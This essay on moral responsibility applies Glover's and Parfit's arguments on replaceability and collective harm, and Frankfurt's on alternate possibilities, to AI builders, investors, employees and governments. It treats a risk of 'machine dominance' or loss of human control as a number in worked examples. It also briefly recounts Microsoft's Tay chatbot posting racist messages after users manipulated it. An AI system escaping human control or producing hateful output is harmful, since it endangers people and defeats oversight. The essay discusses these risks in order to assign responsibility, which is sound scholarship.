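Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in spring 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. He told The New York Times (2023) that part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Fortune (2023) quotes his worry that it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from misusing the technology. He could plead ignorance more credibly than the company founders, because he had long thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away.

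Hinton's excuse is at least partly true. He helped popularize backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, in 1986, but Seppo Linnainmaa had published the mathematics behind it in 1970 and Paul Werbos had proposed using it for neural networks. Still, Hinton was one of the few researchers who kept working on neural networks while most of their colleagues considered them a dead end. Without him, the breakthroughs of the 2010s might have come years later. This fits the broader evidence that if one person doesn't make an important invention, someone else probably will, though perhaps later.

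Barnett and his fellow founders of Mechanize apply the argument to the future. They claim that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. Unlike Hinton, who used the argument to excuse work he regretted, they don't think their work needs an excuse. They expect automation to bring medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people, so they want it to come sooner.

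In arguing this, Barnett and colleagues concede that builders influence when automation arrives. If hastening automation saves people who would have died waiting for a cure, it also brings forward any harm, leaving people less time to prepare. If builders deserve credit for the earlier cures, they are also responsible for the earlier harm. They aren't excused because the harm would have happened eventually, just as a murderer isn't excused because his victim would have died eventually.

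Drago accuses the founders of Mechanize of using inevitability to escape blame, and says that recruiting people is inconsistent with believing the outcome is inevitable. Karl Marx similarly called the workers' revolution a law of history, yet wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start it. Drago argues that people who believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything about it. This goes slightly too far, because someone can be sure that rain will eventually put out a fire and still call the fire department to put it out sooner. The founders are consistent if they mean that the outcome is inevitable but its timing isn't. In that case, the engineers they recruit share responsibility for the timing.

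Recruitment also suggests that the engineers may be hard to replace. Meta reportedly bid a billion dollars for one researcher, which would make no sense if someone nearly as good had been available at an ordinary salary.

### Chemical weapons and stolen beans

*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a 1975 essay by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, examines the excuse that someone else would do it anyway (published in Polish as Glover, 2003). Glover imagined a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks his country shouldn't do this research, but he knows that if he refuses, someone equally qualified will accept. Glover pointed out that the same argument would excuse a hired killer or a gas chamber supervisor, since somebody can always be found for those jobs too.

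Most people would reject the excuse in those cases. But Glover judged acts by their consequences, which made it hard for him to say why. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, he accepted that an act isn't wrong if it would make no difference, but he argued that replacing one person with another usually does make a difference. A scientist who turns the job down can do useful research instead. If he refuses on principle, he may make the work less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts the job and plans to work slowly, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

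Glover admitted that these effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might achieve little by refusing, whereas someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could achieve a lot. The founders of AI companies are more like Russell. Hinton's resignation made news around the world, and a similar decision ten years earlier might have influenced students choosing what to work on.

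Glover also described spirals, in which each person who acts makes others more likely to follow, as in a run on a currency. Spirals are a serious problem for the replaceability argument in AI, because the argument treats other builders' plans as fixed. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and brought out a rival chatbot within months. Google might well have released one eventually, but OpenAI's release affected the timing.

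Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, shows both sides of Glover's argument. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Palantir and other companies took over the work, so Google's withdrawal did not stop it. But the withdrawal changed what one of the world's largest AI developers was willing to do, at least until Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

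People also excuse themselves by saying that their part was tiny. Glover answered this with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The bandits then feel guilty, so on the next raid each takes one bean from every plate. Each plate holds 100 beans, so the villagers again lose their whole lunch, although no single bandit has made a difference that any villager would notice. Glover concluded that someone who causes a hundredth of a noticeable harm should count it as a hundredth, not as zero.

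Elections are different, because a vote changes nothing unless it decides the result. AI research is usually more like the beans example, since most papers and engineering improvements make machines slightly more capable.

### Two gunmen

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (Parfit, 1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if each person's contribution makes no difference. Suppose two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither man shortened the victim's life, because the other shot would have ended it anyway. The New Statesman explains Parfit's best-known example, in which a thousand torturers each press a button that raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together, the torturers leave the victims in agony.

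Four years later Parfit changed his mind. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that we never need to appeal to what a group does together, because what each person did and had reason to believe is enough. If neither gunman knew about the other, each tried to commit murder and deserves the same blame as a successful murderer. If they agreed in advance to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because this made the other more likely to fire. The hardest case is when they made no agreement but each was certain that the other would shoot. Parfit thought their blame would then depend on why they fired.

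AI builders fit none of these cases exactly. They have not agreed to race, but each encourages the others, so they somewhat resemble the gunmen who had an agreement. They also can't be certain what the others will do. Parfit argued that each person should hold back if doing so has no downside and there is even a slight chance that enough others will hold back too. But a builder who stops alone might make things worse if that leaves the lead to a more reckless company. In that case, Parfit's argument doesn't settle what the builder should do.

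Parfit also rejected the idea that each person should take credit for an equal share of what a group achieves. He imagined 100 trapped miners whom four people can rescue together. You could be the fourth, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own. The equal-share view favors joining the rescue, because your share would be 25 lives rather than ten. But if you leave, 110 people survive instead of 100. So being replaceable can be a reason to do something else. An engineer who believes that an AI company could easily fill her job has the same reason to look for work that nobody else would do.

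### Six months

How much responsibility a builder bears can depend heavily on how it is counted, as an example shows. Suppose five teams contribute equally to a new AI technology, and one of them brings it forward by six months. Once the technology arrives, it saves 100,000 lives a year through better medicine, but its misuse kills 20,000 people a year. It also carries a risk of machine dominance, which would be 10% if the technology arrived on the later date. Each year of preparation lowers that risk by one percentage point, so arriving six months early raises it to 10.5%.

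| Way of counting, over the first ten years | Lives saved | Lives lost | Risk of machine dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the difference the team made | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| An equal share of the whole | 200,000 | 40,000 | 2.1 points |
| Taking part in the whole | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 10.5 points |

If the team is responsible only for the difference it made, it is responsible for half a year of the technology's effects and for the lost time to prepare. That is much less than the total, but it still includes 10,000 deaths, so "somebody else would have built it" reduces the team's responsibility without removing it. If taking part counts, the team helped cause all of the technology's effects, even though most of them would have happened anyway.

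Judging builders by the difference each one made gives an odd result when two teams finish on the same day. Suppose the technology would have come six months later if neither team had built it. Each team can truthfully say that it made no difference, since the other was ready. Nobody is then responsible for the 10,000 early deaths, which is the same problem as in the case of the two gunmen.

Builders can be held responsible for taking part, even if someone else would have built the machines. Katz, who writes about shoppers buying the products of wrongdoing, argues that a person can contribute causally to a harm without making a difference to whether it happens. In *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics Is Not about the Worth of Mere Participation*, Petersson (2004) reads Parfit's 1984 argument similarly. But if participation alone is enough, too many people are responsible, including the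 electricity company that powered the computers and the teacher who taught the engineers calculus.

The difference a person's action would make is the better guide when they are deciding what to do, as Parfit's example of the miners shows. Participation matters more when judging people afterward, provided that they knew the risk and meant to contribute. Since machine dominance hasn't happened, builders can so far be responsible only for raising its risk.

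### When the outcome was inevitable

If the determinists are right, nobody could have prevented machine dominance. But Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that someone can be to blame even for an act he couldn't have avoided. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will force him to do it if he is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones had no alternative, but he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black had nothing to do with why he acted.

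Frankfurt added that natural forces could take Black's place. By the same reasoning, the logic of technology could too. He concluded that a person is excused for an inevitable act only if he did it solely because he couldn't have done otherwise. By that standard, a builder who also wanted money, fame or cures is not excused.

A replaceable builder couldn't have changed the outcome, but he could have stayed out of AI, so his excuse is even weaker than Jones's. In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) apply Frankfurt's idea to outcomes. In one of their examples, Sam plans to murder a mayor, and his friend Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that will make him do it if he hesitates. Sam shoots the mayor without hesitating. He is still to blame for the shooting, even though it would have happened whatever he decided.

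Their other main example is more helpful to builders. Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan can't stop it, but she deflects it toward a less populated part of the city. She is responsible for where the missile lands within Washington, but not for it hitting Washington. An AI company that joined the race only to make it safer would like people to see it as Joan. But Joan had nothing to do with the launch, whereas AI companies design the technology, raise money for it and sell access to it.

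Philosophers still dispute Frankfurt's argument. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, objects that if something causes a person to do what he can't avoid doing, he isn't really acting. This doesn't help builders much, because nobody controls their brains. Levy's *Excusing responsibility for the inevitable* is more relevant. It argues that a person who knows about the backup, and what it would do, might be excused even though he acts freely. Sam didn't know about Jack's device, but every AI company knows about its rivals. If Levy is right, a builder who was sure the same machine was coming anyway may have some excuse. That excuse would be stronger if the builder hadn't helped provoke the rivals.

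One way to test a builder's motives is to ask what it would do if its rivals stopped. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A company that kept such a promise even when it had much to lose would show that it had been racing only because others were. Barnett and colleagues openly fail the test, since they write that people should be glad about full automation.

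### The careful developer

A builder's strongest defence is that it matters who builds the technology first. Altman made an early version of this argument in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public when Musk sued OpenAI. He thought that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." Anthropic has described its existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

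Unlike an outside critic, a careful developer can study the most capable models directly, delay releasing a dangerous one, and show rivals and regulators that a safeguard works. Building AI for these reasons needn't be a rationalization. If a reckless driver is about to take the wheel of a bus, a careful driver who takes it first helps the passengers, even if she would rather nobody drove the bus.

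Delay could also do harm. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a six-month delay would mean about 3 million more deaths. But the delay might also lower the chance of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people. If it lowered that chance by more than about 1 in 2,700, it would save more lives than it lost, on average. Nobody knows whether six months of preparation would achieve that, or whether AI would save so many people so soon. Machine dominance might also kill nobody, in which case the number of deaths would not measure what people would lose.

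Whether the careful developer helps depends on how much it speeds up the race. Suppose that without it, a careless company would build the technology with a 10% risk of disaster. The careful one has an even chance of getting there first, and if it does, the risk is only 6%. On average, its entry lowers the risk to 8%. But the careless company now has another rival and cuts corners to keep up, and the careful company has to hurry as well. If the hurry adds one point to the risk whoever wins, the average is 9%, and joining was still worthwhile. If it adds three points, the average is 11%, and everyone would have been safer if the careful company had stayed out. More generally, entering helps if:

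p × g > s

Here *p* is the chance that the careful company leads, *g* is how much its lead lowers the risk, and *s* is how much its entry raises the risk by speeding up the race. A company that hopes to raise money has reason to overestimate *p* and *g* and underestimate *s*.

The objection that every competitor can say the same does little to refute Hinton's version of the argument, because every builder could be replaceable, just as every qualified chemist could be in Glover's example. Asking "what if everybody did that?" doesn't help either. Glover cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a full description of the act has to include the fact that someone else would otherwise do it. Under that description, asking what happens if everybody does it gets the same answer as asking what happens if one person does.

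The objection works much better against the careful developer, because if four companies each claim to be the safest, at least three are wrong. People who set out to correct the race also kept adding competitors to it. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's wanted an alternative to OpenAI, and in 2023 Musk founded xAI, which he also presented as a safer choice.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* examines this belief in the essays by Altman and Amodei. It argues that both men present their companies as indispensable to a good future, without drawing attention to the fact that they are businesses. The similarity is suggestive because the two companies compete and have reasons to sound different. But a self-serving claim can still be true, so a company's conduct is better evidence than its essays.

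The best evidence that a company is careful is a decision that goes against its commercial interests, such as holding back a profitable model, accepting outside audits or supporting laws that would bind the company itself. Promises that depend on what rivals do are less reassuring. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might relax some of its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, subject to conditions including that the change not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This reasoning is sound if a company is responsible only for the difference its own actions make, but if every company adopted the same policy, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

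### Many hands

Even if builders as a group are responsible, it is hard to say how much responsibility each person has. Spiekermann's *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (2014) describes the same problem in environmental harm, where millions of plastic bags do a lot of damage even though each person's bag does almost nothing. In *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010), Vallentyne complained that philosophers had barely explored how someone could be partly responsible for an outcome.

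Coeckelbergh points out that sharing responsibility doesn't mean sharing it equally. In 2016 Microsoft had to shut down Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages after Twitter users taught it to. In one analysis, the designers and the people who decided to release Tay were mainly to blame, not the users, though Coeckelbergh isn't sure the users deserved so much less blame. He adds that the people involved often have an interest in misrepresenting what they did. Investigators therefore need records of who did what and when, as they have for plane crashes.

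A person's blame for a harm doesn't shrink because more people took part. If an eleventh person joins ten bank robbers, the first ten are just as guilty as before. Compensation does have to be divided, because the victims can recover their losses only once. A company's lawyers may reasonably argue that it should pay 20% of the damages, but it doesn't follow that its chief executive is only 20% to blame.

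Founders usually have the largest share of the responsibility. They chose to start the company, they know the most about the risks, and they decide how much to spend on safety and when to release a model. They are also the hardest to replace.

Employees' share of the responsibility varies more. A junior engineer who quits may delay nothing, while a leading researcher might take a whole project with her. Employees also have power together that none of them has alone. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within five days. They could have used the same power to demand a delay or an outside audit. An employee who could join such a demand but doesn't can't excuse herself entirely by saying that she makes little difference alone.

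Investors rarely decide how a model is built, and many know little about the technology. But somebody who puts $1 billion into an AI company can ask for safeguards as a condition of investing, and is much more responsible than someone whose pension fund owns a few shares. Money is the easiest contribution to replace when many people want to invest. It was much harder to replace in 2010, when DeepMind had few other sources of funding.

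Governments didn't start the leading companies, though they have paid for research and bought the products. They are responsible mainly because they can change the rules for every rival at once, which no company can do. They are like the guards at the youth prison, whose job was to prevent harm from other people's choices. A government can't excuse itself by saying that another company would have built the machine, since it could have regulated that company too. It can say that another country would have built it, which is a better excuse if the government has tried and failed to reach an agreement.

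Some governments have begun to use this power. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists loss of human control among the risks signatories should assess. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. Both laws hold each company responsible for its own models, regardless of what its rivals would have built.
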